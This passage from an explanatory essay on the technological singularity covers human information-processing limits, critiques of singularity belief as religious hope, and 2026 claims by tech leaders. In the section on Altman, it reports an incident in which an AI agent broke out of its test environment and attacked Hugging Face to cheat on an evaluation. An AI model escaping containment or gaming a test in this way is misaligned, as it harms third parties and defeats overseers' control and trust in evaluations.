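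#### What critics dispute

The main objection is that the count leaves out most of what the nervous system does. According to Xie and Alanwar, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the nervous system's neurons. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

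Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, similarly interprets 10 bits per second as the rate of the slow, high-level choices that guide faster processes. A person turning a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices a second about which face to turn, while the fingers, muscles and sense of touch handle a great deal of detail that the measure leaves out. Jiang adds that the measurements don't rule out a faster stream of thought that is never expressed in behaviour.

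Excluding unconscious movement matters little for the singularity, because people don't use it to follow events. A more serious problem is that bits don't measure importance. Whether a war has begun is one bit of information, but it matters more than the thousands of bits in a page of random digits. A slow reader can therefore follow a great deal of change if somebody chooses the right bits.

Jiang also observes that a short sentence can convey a great deal when both speakers share a language, a history and a situation. Rapid change could weaken this advantage. Expert typists slow down sharply when copying random letters, because they can no longer rely on familiar patterns. If new developments resembled what people already knew less and less, each one would take more words to explain, and people taking in information at the same rate would learn about fewer of them. This is a plausible way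 for people to lose track, but nobody has measured it for technological change.

Lifespan also limits how much a person can take in. At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in less than 4 gigabytes in a hundred years. Implants or genetic changes might raise the rate, although the neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could bypass the limit.

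Zheng and Meister come closest to the idea of the singularity when they discuss self-driving cars. People designed roads for drivers who think at 10 bits per second. Once people no longer drive, engineers could rebuild the roads for machines that think at thousands of bits per second, and people would have to keep off them as snails should keep off a highway. The example involves faster machines, but not machines that improve themselves or have superhuman insight. A road could become too fast for people and still be predictable to the engineers who built it.

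### Stross's *Accelerando*

At the start of Stross's novel, Manfred Macx makes his living by having ideas and giving them away. To stay current, he has to take in more than a megabyte of text a day, plus several gigabytes of sound and video. A megabyte is about a million characters, which would take him between six and ten hours to read at the speeds in the table, not counting the time for sound and video.

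He manages with computerised glasses and software agents that search, filter and store information for him. When a thief steals the glasses, he can barely remember who he is or what he was doing. His ability to follow the world now depends on equipment outside his brain, so his biology alone no longer sets the limit.

The threshold also differs between people. Manfred's daughter Amber grows up with technology that disoriented her parents' generation, and she finds it ordinary. When members of her crew later argue about whether the singularity has happened, one dates it to 1969, when computers first exchanged data over the network that became the internet.

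Later in the novel, machine minds take apart the inner planets to build computers and run an economy called Economics 2.0. Ordinary people can't take part in it without altering themselves until they are no longer recognisably human. They are unable to keep up in the most literal sense, since they can no longer earn a living or negotiate with those who control the Solar System. By then, though, superhuman intelligence is the cause. The opening chapters illustrate step 4 better, because business, software, surveillance and new inventions exhaust Manfred well before any machine has surpassed humans.

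### Pedersen's singularity in human attention

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026), a half-joking blog post from February 2026, gave a date when people would fail to keep up. Pedersen collected five measures related to AI progress and looked for a finite-time singularity in each. The resulting date was a Tuesday in July 2034, which Pedersen displayed to the millisecond, with a countdown. Pedersen called the exercise "unhinged".

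The method was to fit each measure with a hyperbola:

y = k / (T − t) + c

As before, T is the date of the singularity, while k and c adjust the curve's height and position. Pedersen tried many values of T to see which fitted each measure best. If a measure is approaching infinity at a certain date, the fit should be best at that date and get worse on either side. If it's rising in a straight line, the fit keeps improving as T moves further away, because a short stretch of a hyperbola is almost straight when T is distant.

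Only one measure had a best date: the number of research papers in the previous twelve months about "emergence", meaning abilities that appear in AI models without anyone designing them. Straight lines fitted the other four measures better. Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them was growing at an accelerating rate, so the singularity was in "human attention, not machine capability".

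Pedersen admitted that one series did all the work. Without the paper count, the calculated date moved to the far end of whatever range the program searched. When a reader found errors in three of the test scores, Pedersen corrected them, and the date didn't move by a millisecond. But the claim that machines are improving steadily has a further weakness, because most of the other measures were unlikely to show anything else:

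| Measure | How it entered the calculation | Obstacle to finding a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI | As a percentage | Nothing can score above 100% |
| Amount of text a dollar buys from an AI model | As a logarithm | Exponential growth becomes a straight line |
| Time between major AI releases | Inverted, so that shorter counts as better | Hyperbolic growth can also give a straight line |
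| Share of code written by AI | Two data points | The share can't exceed 100%, and a curve with two adjustable constants fits any two points |
| Papers about emergence | Yearly total | None, since a count has no fixed ceiling |

If a dollar buys 1,000 words one year, 10,000 the next and 100,000 the year after, the logarithms are 3, 4 and 5. These plot as a straight line, but the amount is growing tenfold every year, which people would not normally call a constant rate of improvement. A true hyperbola would still bend upward on a logarithmic scale, but so much more gently than on an ordinary scale that the bend might not be visible in a short, uneven series.

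A capped score has the opposite problem. If a model gets 80% on a test and its successors halve the errors each year, they score 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The gains shrink from 10 points to 5 to 2.5, even though the error rate falls by the same proportion each time. A model that knows slightly more than the questions require would also get the same score as one that knows vastly more.

The release intervals may also hide acceleration. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes half the time left before the singularity, so the intervals fall in a straight line when plotted against time. If "inverted" means that Pedersen divided one by each interval, the acceleration would become visible, but if he only turned the scale upside down, the line would stay straight.

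The paper count is also a doubtful measure of attention. It rises when more people work on AI, when "emergent" becomes a fashionable word, or when researchers use AI to write faster. None of these means that AI is surprising people more often than they can cope with. Finding that threshold would require measuring both the number of surprises and people's capacity to deal with them, and Pedersen measured neither. Even with the right data, the date when the curve reaches infinity would be the wrong one to look for, because the curve would pass any finite capacity earlier.

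The post's more serious claim is that in 2034 people will lose the ability to make "coherent collective decisions about machines", and that this loss has already begun. The evidence is mixed. For instance, employers announced 1.1 million layoffs in 2025 but cited AI for only about 55,000, or 5%. The complaint that laws lag the technology by several generations of models is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the fitted curve.

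### Nobody has ever followed everything

If the singularity is the point where people can't keep up with change, it may have happened long ago. Scholars have complained since antiquity about having too much to read. In 1545 the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner published a bibliography of about 10,000 works. Xie and Alanwar give a modern reading speed of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 100,000-word book takes seven hours, and 10,000 such books would take 24 years at eight hours a day.

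A similar calculation suggests that even a tireless reader would have fallen behind science around 1890. Someone who read 7,000-word papers for eight hours every day could finish about 6,000 a year. Scientists now publish roughly three million a year, and if that number had doubled every fifteen years, it would have passed 6,000 at about that time. The growth was not so regular, and a reader would also have to understand the papers. But no one has been able to follow all of science for a very long time, and civilisation has not become unmanageable as a result.

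A view that judges the pace of change against one brain sets the threshold much too low, because people rely on one another's knowledge. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, whose example Xie and Alanwar retell, pointed out that a person who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use the word "elm" correctly, because the community includes experts who can tell them apart. Patients likewise use medicines they don't understand.

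Defenders of this view can reply that collective decisions matter more than individual knowledge. Not every citizen needs to understand a new technology, but a society does need to notice a serious problem, agree on a response and carry it out before the problem has changed. If this takes five years, the response will be useful for most of the period between major changes when those come every twenty years, but it will arrive several versions out of date when they come every year.

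This reply successfully defends the view against the example of science, because experts can divide knowledge among themselves more easily than a society can divide a decision. A hundred members of a parliament can read a hundred reports in the time one person takes to read one. But if each member speaks for ten minutes, the debate lasts almost seventeen hours. More members bring more knowledge but also lengthen the debate, so the slowness of human speech still matters.

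The European Union's AI Act shows both the lag and the ability to adjust. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and they added rules for general-purpose models before adopting the law in 2024. Pedersen notes that the EU has since delayed the rules for high-risk uses to 2027, six years after the proposal. But a government may postpone rules because companies object or the details aren't ready, so a delay alone doesn't show that it can no longer decide.

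The reply also changes the original claim. Elections, consultation periods and court procedures take as long as they do largely because people designed them that way. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, although developing a vaccine usually takes about ten years. Manufacturers and regulators saved time by doing in parallel what they normally do in sequence, without anyone having to think faster. A law can also avoid going out of date by regulating results, for example by holding a manufacturer liable for injuries whatever the product contains.

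Toffler himself proposed an ombudsman to investigate the effects of new technology, and communities where people could live at a slower pace, with weekly newspapers and only a few hours of television a day. He believed societies could learn to control the rate of change, so he did not think it would inevitably exceed human limits. The biological limit would become decisive only if a society had already simplified its procedures, delegated what it could to experts and machines, and still made its decisions too late.

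## The view that the word expresses a belief more than a forecast

Some critics of the singularity think that checking claims about growth rates or human throughput against measurements misses the point. In their view, people believe in the singularity for much the same reasons that people have always believed in the end of the world and a life after death, and anyone who announces it reveals more about their own hopes than about the future.

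### The rapture of the nerds

The critics' favourite phrase, "the Rapture for nerds", comes from the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998), in which a character uses it to dismiss the singularity. Many evangelical Christians expect a Rapture, when God will lift believers to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The joke is about the attitude of people who believe in the singularity and doesn't deny that the event is possible. In the novel, people copied their minds into computers long ago, and their descendants occupy Jupiter.

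Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross based a comic novel on the phrase, *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012). In the novel, set late in the twenty-first century, about a billion people still live on Earth, and the rest have left for a cloud of computers that fills the inner Solar System. The minds in the cloud keep sending down designs for inventions that could wreck industries and cultures, so juries of ordinary people decide which ones to allow. Huw Jones, a Welsh potter who hates technology, is called to serve on one in Libya. His jury duty takes the place of the wars and plagues that people left behind face in Christian accounts of the Rapture.

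### The argument from resemblance

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec at length with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient writers felt alienated from a world where evil prevailed. They expected God to replace it with a perfect one, where the faithful would live in purified bodies. In the modern books, the body's weaknesses, including ignorance and death, take the place of evil. The new world is a universe full of computation, and the new bodies are machines or software. Geraci also concluded that such promises help robotics and AI researchers win public attention, prestige and research money.

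In full, the critics' argument has four steps:

1. Apocalyptic religions promise a total transformation of the world, by a date that believers may live to see, with immortality for an elect.
2. Believers in the singularity expect the same things.
3. People want these things whether or not there is any evidence that they are coming.
4. Desire therefore explains the belief better than evidence does.

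Step 2 is truer of some writers than of others:

| Feature | Kurzweil | Vinge in 1993 | Good in 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total transformation | People merge with machines | The human era ends | Machines leave human intelligence far behind |
| A date | 2045 | Between 2005 and 2030 | Probably before 2000 |
| Immortality | Yes, first through medicine | Possible, but a problem in itself | No |
| An elect | People who live long enough and accept the upgrade | Perhaps a "sinister elite" | No |

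The comparison describes Kurzweil well. Good shares only the transformation and the date, which any forecast of a large change would have.

*About the "Singularity"* (2013), a blog post from the literary magazine Kenyon Review, argues that Western thinkers since the Enlightenment have put human beings in God's place, and that the singularity completes the substitution. In its account, people create a mind that knows everything and spreads through the universe, and then they withdraw, like a God who hides from his creation. The post also notes that Kurzweil promises the survival of a person's own mind, as Judaism, Christianity and Islam do, whereas in Hinduism and Buddhism personality does not carry over from one life to the next. This comparison is the best evidence in the post for a religious inheritance, because fear of death alone wouldn't explain why the promise takes the Western form.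 But people may want to go on being themselves without having learned it from any scripture.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to develop virtual reality, criticised the belief from inside the industry. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), he compared books about the singularity in computer science departments to pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops. He worried more about the belief's effect on people now than about whether it was true. If a machine seems intelligent, either it has improved or its users have lowered their standards, and they can't tell which from a conversation with it. Lanier thought that people lower their standards all the time. His examples were bankers who trusted algorithms to judge the risk of loans before the financial crisis of 2008, and schools that teach pupils to do well on tests a computer can mark. People who expect machines to surpass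 them soon have another reason to defer to machines.

His objection that users lower their standards to make machines seem intelligent was stronger when the main evidence for machine intelligence was conversation. AI now proves theorems, and a wrong proof is still wrong if users lower their standards.

### What the resemblance can show

Step 4 is a claim about why people believe in the singularity, and a belief can be true whatever its cause. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis coined "Bulverism" in 1941 for assuming that opponents are wrong and then explaining how they came to be so silly. Whatever Good's motives were, a critic who wants to refute him has to show that an ultraintelligent machine is impossible or, as Thorstad tries to do, that its improvements would gradually stop.

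The Kenyon Review post holds that asking whether Kurzweil's idea is accurate mistakes the nature of prophecy. Its author illustrates how hopeless accurate prediction would be by imagining someone in 1914 trying to predict the next hundred years, and thinks that not even H. G. Wells could have produced anything as strange as what happened. But in 1914 Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on cities. The story is shaped like an apocalypse, with a war that destroys the old order and survivors who found a peaceful world state. Wells was right about the bombs, although no world state has formed. The book's apocalyptic shape was therefore not a good reason to dismiss all its forecasts, even though some were wrong.

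The resemblance does affect how much weight other people should give to the belief. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a singularity is coming, then hears an enthusiast predict one. If the enthusiast was 90% likely to predict one in a world where it was coming and 10% likely in a world where it wasn't, the listener should now be 90% sure. If the enthusiast wants immortality so badly that the 10% rises to 80%, the listener should be only about 53% sure. Wishful thinking can make the prediction nearly worthless as evidence for a singularity, but it isn't evidence against one.

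Researchers have looked for wishful thinking in the dates predicted for the Singularity. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, drawing on an observation by the computer scientist Pattie Maes, proposed that forecasters tend to place the event as late as possible within their own lifetimes. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found no tendency for the dates to fall just before the forecaster's expected death. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, which suggests guesswork more than religious hope.

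Kurzweil wrote in reply, in *The Singularity Is Near*, that he hadn't been looking for a substitute for religion and that he began studying trends in technology to time his inventions. That may well be how he began, but it doesn't explain why he went on to predict the end of death.

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon writer and transhumanist, readily accepts the comparison with religion. He regards talk of the singularity as partly religious ideology and considers Kurzweil evidence that religion is evolving instead of dying out. His article "The Transfiguration Is Near" discusses the apostle Paul's teaching that some people will pass from mortality to immortality without dying. Cannon calls this "forth-telling" in contrast to "fore-telling", drawing on an older distinction between a prophet who urges people toward a future and one who predicts it. He nevertheless declines to call himself a Singularitarian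 and doesn't treat the singularity as automatic salvation.

A prophet who motivates people can be useful without being accurate. But people deciding how to invest or what laws to pass need a prediction, so it matters a good deal to them whether a statement about the Singularity is a forecast or an expression of belief.

### How AI researchers gave up the word

For about a decade, the most prominent research group concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI had "Singularity" in its name. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with supporters Brian and Sabine Atkins. He first hoped to bring about self-improving AI as quickly as possible, but came to think it would probably be dangerous unless its designers solved some hard problems first. From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where Kurzweil and other speakers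 used the word in different senses.

In 2008, Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which is not an accredited university, at a NASA research park in California. It teaches executives and entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies, so its name refers to accelerating change, whereas the institute's name referred to an intelligence explosion.

Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit in December 2012. As part of the deal, the Singularity Institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute gave branding as its reason, and the announcement did not reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. Still, the sale left the word "singularity" with the people who used it for technology in general.

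A year later, in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave an intellectual reason for avoiding the word. People had used "singularity" in many different senses, and it had acquired an "almost millenarian" aura of technological utopia. Most of those senses had nothing to do with his argument, so he thought he could be clearer without the word, and he wrote about an intelligence explosion and the speed of takeoff instead. In doing so he conceded part of the religious critics' case, since the word had become so associated with hope that a writer who wanted readers to weigh an argument about risk had to avoid it.

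AISafety.info lists some of the narrower terms that alignment researchers have coined. "FOOM", roughly a synonym for hard takeoff, is associated with a debate in which Yudkowsky expected a sudden local jump and Hanson a more gradual change spread across many projects. Nate Soares's "sharp left turn" is an event in which an AI's abilities quickly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour doesn't. Someone can disagree with either claim without settling what a singularity is.

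### The announcements of 2026

Leaders of technology companies began using the word again in 2026. Clark (2026) gives the fullest account in *Import AI 477*, an issue of his newsletter that includes his 17 October lecture to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok. Stripe's founders made their claim in a letter to investors dated 19 August (Stripe, 2026). The other leaders used the word in interviews, on stage or in very short posts.

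| Speaker | Month | Position claimed | Definition offered | Nearest meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | January | Already entered | A point of no return | Irreversible change, which is part of Kurzweil's definition |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | May | In the "foothills" | The era around the arrival of human-level AI | Transformation of human life |
| Altman | July | "In" it | None | Unclear |
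| Stripe's founders | August | Began on 1 January | A large upward turn in long-run trends | Accelerating change, or a phase transition |
| Clark | October | Began in 2026 | AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up | Change too fast to follow |
| Musk | November | Arrived | None, but he linked it to superintelligence | Emergence of superintelligence |
| Altman | December | "On the eve" of it | None | Self-improvement or the prediction horizon, judging by the context |

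#### Musk and Altman

Musk made his January claim on a podcast with Diamandis. LaPresse (2026) reported it alongside news that xAI, Musk's AI company, had closed a $20 billion funding round. He compared the singularity to an event horizon, meaning that nobody can go back, whereas Vinge meant that nobody can see ahead. Musk expected extraordinary abundance on the other side. As evidence, he cited the exponential growth of AI through better algorithms, chips and data. But an exponential curve has no point of no return, so this growth doesn't explain why history should have passed one in January 2026.

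Musk kept announcing the Singularity after January. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reports that in February he described a website where AI agents post to one another as the beginning of the singularity. In July he wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity". On 22 November, in a post reproduced in *Elon Musk* (Mark, 2026), he wrote: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." If the word meant the arrival of superintelligence, his January announcement was at least ten months early.

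Electrek (2026), an electric-car news site, compared Musk's January claim with his earlier predictions. In 2024 he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in every area, would arrive by 2025. When that year ended without it, he moved the date to 2026.

Altman's statements about the singularity don't follow a consistent order. In a blog post of June 2025, "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon". In July 2026 he said on a podcast that people were now "in the singularity". On another podcast, which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz released on 6 December, he put them "on the eve" of it. The first and last statements are compatible, because a black hole's horizon comes before its singularity, but the July remark doesn't fit with the December one.

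*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects the July remark with an incident the week before, which may explain what changed. An agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Musk's July post was a reply to someone who had mentioned the same attack. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, was unimpressed and said a singularity would also require the AI to set its own goals and keep itself running. This agent was trying to finish a task that people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down.

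By December, Altman was talking about recursive self-improvement (RSI). Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as doubting that all would go well for people if developers "push the button on full RSI". If the singularity begins when someone pushes that button, "on the eve" is a reasonable description and "in" was premature. But Altman also said he wanted governments to limit how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence, so that people could still make good predictions about the future, which sounds more like Vinge's horizon. He named no threshold or date, though he did predict nanobots, space elevators and an end to the common cold. The closest he came to present evidence was the emergence of start-ups in which two or three founders direct a large fleet of AI agents.

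#### Hassabis's foothills

Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind at the time, said at Davos in January that AI systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). In a television interview the same week, he called Musk's claim "very premature", according to a summary by Stellar Moments, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). Four months later he closed Google's annual developer conference by saying that humanity was standing in the foothills of the singularity.

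Hassabis explained the phrase a few days later at Stanford's business school, where he defined the singularity as the era "in and around" the arrival of AGI, which he expected in about 2030 (Stanford GSB, 2026). He said that people looking back in ten years would realise where they had been standing. This definition is milder than the phrase sounded on stage, and it doesn't really contradict the January statement, since being in the foothills means that the singularity is still ahead. He was less careful in an interview for Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, where he said that the word "means the era that we're in".

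Hassabis's evidence was that agents had started to work, and that AI was now writing code properly and speeding up parts of science and mathematics. He didn't believe that AI was improving itself yet. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he described the present state as "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make human engineers more productive. His view implies that the singularity, as Good defined it, had not begun.

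#### Stripe's first of January

Stripe's founders first used the word in public half-jokingly. In Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* (2026), given at the company's spring conference, a speaker welcomes the audience to day 119 of the singularity, counting from New Year's Day. He calls this "a bit tongue in cheek", but "only a bit", and shows a chart of new businesses launching on Stripe each month, a number he says has begun a "parabolic" rise. Businesspeople use "parabolic" for any steep curve, but a mathematical parabola eventually falls behind every exponential and never becomes infinite.

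In the more sober August letter, the founders call the term "fuzzy" and distance themselves from the "millenarian forecasts" that often accompany it. Bostrom's complaint is similar, but he concluded that he should drop the word. The founders say they saw a large change in long-run trends, above all in how many people were starting companies, and decided to take it seriously.

Kahn obtained some of the figures. Sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, the biggest jump in its history, and the number of companies incorporating through its Atlas service more than doubled. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median business that joined in 2025 had at the same stage. That last figure is some evidence against the possibility, raised in *The silicon god delusion*, a newsletter from the *Financial Times* blog Alphaville, that Stripe had found a rapid increase in start-ups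 without customers.

Something real has probably happened, but it looks like a fall in the cost of starting a business. According to Kahn, an analysis of US Census data found that one-person firms had increased by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed about flat. The keynote also shows that the number of new businesses on Stripe jumped at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and never returned to its old level. If a lasting change in that trend is enough to count as a singularity, one also began in 2020.

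The founders' long-range ambition could also be achieved without a singularity. They ask readers to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, roughly ten times its present size, which it would reach in less than eighty years at 3% annual growth.

#### Clark's lecture

Clark told an audience of economists, bankers and officials that there was now "convincing evidence" that the singularity had begun. He defined it as a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up, and he quoted Vinge in support. The quotation doesn't quite match the definition. In it, Vinge was describing progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence, while Clark's definition requires only that AI raise the pace, which a great many competent but unoriginal machines could do.

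Clark predicts a good deal in the lecture, although its title, "Inside the Event Horizon", also implies a future that nobody can predict. He expects AI to change science and robotics next, in the way it has changed software. He also expects faster innovation across the economy, and both great wealth and great danger.

He supported this with examples:

- In mathematics, AI had helped to solve long-standing problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize.
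- Biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and drugs that AI had largely designed were in trials.
- AI systems could increasingly operate laboratory equipment by themselves.
- Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

The mathematics is the strongest of these. Ten days before the lecture, *Fortune* had reported that OpenAI had released 722 papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems. Mathematicians told Kahn that they might need months or years to work through the papers, so in at least one field people are already behind in the sense that Clark defined.

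His wider claim, that science as a whole will speed up, has much less evidence behind it. Clark acknowledges that for fifty years countries have employed more and more researchers while the productivity of each one has fallen. To show that AI has reversed this decline, he would need figures for research productivity rather than striking examples. The amount of code researchers write is a poor substitute. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, while its researchers were writing almost ten times as much code.

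#### What the speakers gain

Hassabis told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms to make governments, economists and the public prepare sooner. At Stanford he suggested that other AI companies might have ulterior motives for some of their messages, such as raising money. Geraci had made a similar point about roboticists sixteen years earlier.

Musk's announcement coincided with a large funding round, and Electrek considered his talk of AI an attempt to attach Tesla, whose car sales were falling, to the excitement about AI. Stripe's founders used the singularity to defend keeping their company private, which they told shareholders in a letter was a growing advantage in a less predictable world. Primack and Lawler (2026), in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, took this to mean that Stripe would stay private indefinitely. The same letter announced Stripe's largest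 acquisition, which Primack and Lawler report cost more than $8 billion.

Clark has a less obvious interest. He told his readers that he was both describing events in AI and helping to bring them about. A speech about the power of AI is good publicity for a company that sells it, but he also told the IMF that the technology might bring great peril, and companies don't usually promote their products by warning about them. The limits on AI that Altman wants would restrict his own product.

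Like the longing for immortality, these motives make a claim weaker evidence without making it false. The people making these announcements also know things that outsiders don't, because their companies have models that nobody else has used. The vagueness of the announcements is a more serious problem. When Musk predicted AGI by 2025, anyone could see at the end of the year that it hadn't come. Nobody can check in the same way whether the world has entered a singularity, because none of the speakers has said what would make them take the claim back. Stripe's founders could most easily do so, by naming a number of new companies per month below which the singularity would be over.

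## Whether one kind of singularity can happen without the others

Writers disagree about whether a singularity requires minds greater than human ones. Vinge thought it did, because ordinary progress would bring only a glut of inventions that people never absorbed. He believed that von Neumann had used the word to mean ordinary progress.

### Whether superhuman intelligence is essential

Vinge's first argument was that ordinary progress would end if nobody managed to build a thinking machine. He suggested that people might fail to build one because a brain cell does far more computing than most believe. In the early 2000s, engineers would then find hardware improving more slowly, because they couldn't automate the design work needed to improve it further. People would probably see the period when progress ended as a golden age.

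Vinge's second argument was that superhuman minds would change how problems get solved. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can try out actions in their heads, which makes them thousands of times faster at many problems. He expected superhuman minds to bring a similarly large change. Inventions such as a better engine or a cheaper phone don't change the kind of mind that solves problems.

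Later events have weakened the first argument. Chips kept doubling regularly into the 2010s, and engineers automated much of the design work with software that nobody considers superhuman. In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody works out how to "do the software". The Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, summarized this as a future in which hardware keeps improving but software fails to keep pace. Language models have since made that future look unlikely too. The second argument doesn't depend on either forecast.

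On the other side, one can argue that the effects on human life matter more than their cause. In "Can We Survive Technology?", an essay published in *Fortune* in 1955, von Neumann argued that the Earth was becoming too small for its technology. The effects of nuclear weapons and, he expected, control of the climate would reach across the whole Earth, so nations could no longer avoid affecting one another. He wrote that "for progress there is no cure". The essay discusses automation but not superhuman minds, so it supports Vinge's reading of him. It also describes how ordinary inventions could end human affairs as people know them.

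Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* points out that people have been making themselves more intelligent throughout history. With pencil and paper, for example, a person can multiply ten-digit numbers, which is very hard to do unaided. The essay avoids the question of whose intelligence counts by proposing to measure the singularity by the growth of the world economy, which it predicts will rise from about 5% a year to between 70% and 100%. By this measure, a superhuman machine that hardly affected total output would not count as a singularity.

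Bostrom considered part of the dispute merely verbal. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion, reprinted in the collection by Brin and colleagues, he separated three ideas: extremely fast technological development, superhuman AI, and a date beyond which people can predict nothing. If the first two came true and the third didn't, people could say either that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. That choice of words is a matter of convenience, but whether one of the three can happen without the others is a substantive question.

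### Shalizi's singularity in the past

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the singularity has already happened. In physics, an event's past light-cone contains everything that could have influenced it, and his short essay *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) identifies the singularity with the industrial revolution. He goes through the usual description point by point:

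- Technology grew exponentially, but even geniuses couldn't predict where it would lead.
- Human ecology, ways of thinking and social organisation changed profoundly.
- People overcame old limits of space and time.
- They embraced the fusion of humanity and machines.
- Vast, inhuman systems for processing information appeared, namely markets and bureaucracies.
- Those systems kept drawing more of the world into themselves.

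In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons calculated that if British coal production kept growing at 3.5% a year, it would reach 2.6 billion tons in 1961. Actual production that year was less than 200 million tons. Jevons wanted to show that such growth couldn't last, and he was right. But he expected expensive coal to hold Britain back, and he dismissed petroleum as too scarce to replace it.

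Shalizi's example is convincing for acceleration, since even the lower of Hanson's estimates puts the world economy's growth at about 60 times its previous rate. It is less convincing for unpredictability. Jevons failed to foresee the twentieth century but could have understood a description of it, whereas the unpredictability Vinge describes comes from minds that people could not follow even with an explanation.

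Markets and bureaucracies don't fill that gap. A market sets prices for more goods than any person could track, but it can't prove a theorem or design an engine. Shalizi himself writes that these systems "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence".

Shalizi's claim that the singularity was over by the end of 1918 is also doubtful. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who has discussed Shalizi's essay, divides the period after 1750 into two stages. The first, up to 1870, opened up the possibilities, and the second, up to 2010, set the patterns of modern life. The world's population and economy both grew faster in the 1960s than they ever had before 1918.

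In *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson explains how technology can speed up its own progress without a superhuman designer. Tools can help improve one another in a circle. For example, steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, the coal helped make iron, and the iron went into better engines. When such a circle is short and its links are strong, all its tools improve quickly until the favourable conditions run out. Hanson counts at most three of these "storms" in history that changed the growth rate of the world economy.

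### *The Age of Em*

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a much faster transition, and he thinks people can predict its broad outline. In his scenario, engineers learn to copy human brains into computers before anyone works out how to write an equally capable program from scratch. Nobody understands the copies, which he calls "ems", well enough to redesign them. Ems think as people do, but typically about a thousand times as fast, which makes them weakly superhuman in Vinge's terms.

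Hanson applies ordinary economics and physics to this world:

1. An employer can copy a trained worker for the price of the hardware, so competition pushes wages down to roughly what it costs to run an em.
2. Factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines, so the economy doubles about every month.
3. A signal to the other side of the world and back takes at least a tenth of a second, which feels like nearly two minutes to an em. Ems that work together therefore crowd into a few dense cities.
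4. Ordinary people can't compete for jobs, so they live on their investments if they have any.

Sandberg reviewed growth models and reached a conclusion similar to the second step. The models suggest that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once people can copy minds.

Nobody has tested these predictions, and they depend on the ems remaining human in character. If engineers learned to redesign them, the basis for predicting their behaviour would weaken. Hanson expects the age of ems to last only a year or two, though two years would feel like two thousand to a typical em, and he doesn't claim to know what will replace it. Still, the book is a coherent example of growth that would go far beyond anything in history and that people could understand in advance.

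The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling described a milder example from real life. According to a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2004), he observed that computer networks had "accelerated wildly" while water networks had not, and that the world was "still intelligible". His observation was true, but we can learn little from it about superhuman minds, because none existed.

### Superhuman minds in a slow world

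The opposite case is a superhuman AI that has to wait for slow experiments. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, one for design and nine for laboratory work and trials. An AI that designed the drug instantly would save only a year.

A better designer could also waste fewer trials. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If an AI chose drugs well enough that half of them succeeded, five times as many would reach patients, though each would still take nine years. But the number could not keep rising this way, because even perfect choices would only double it again.

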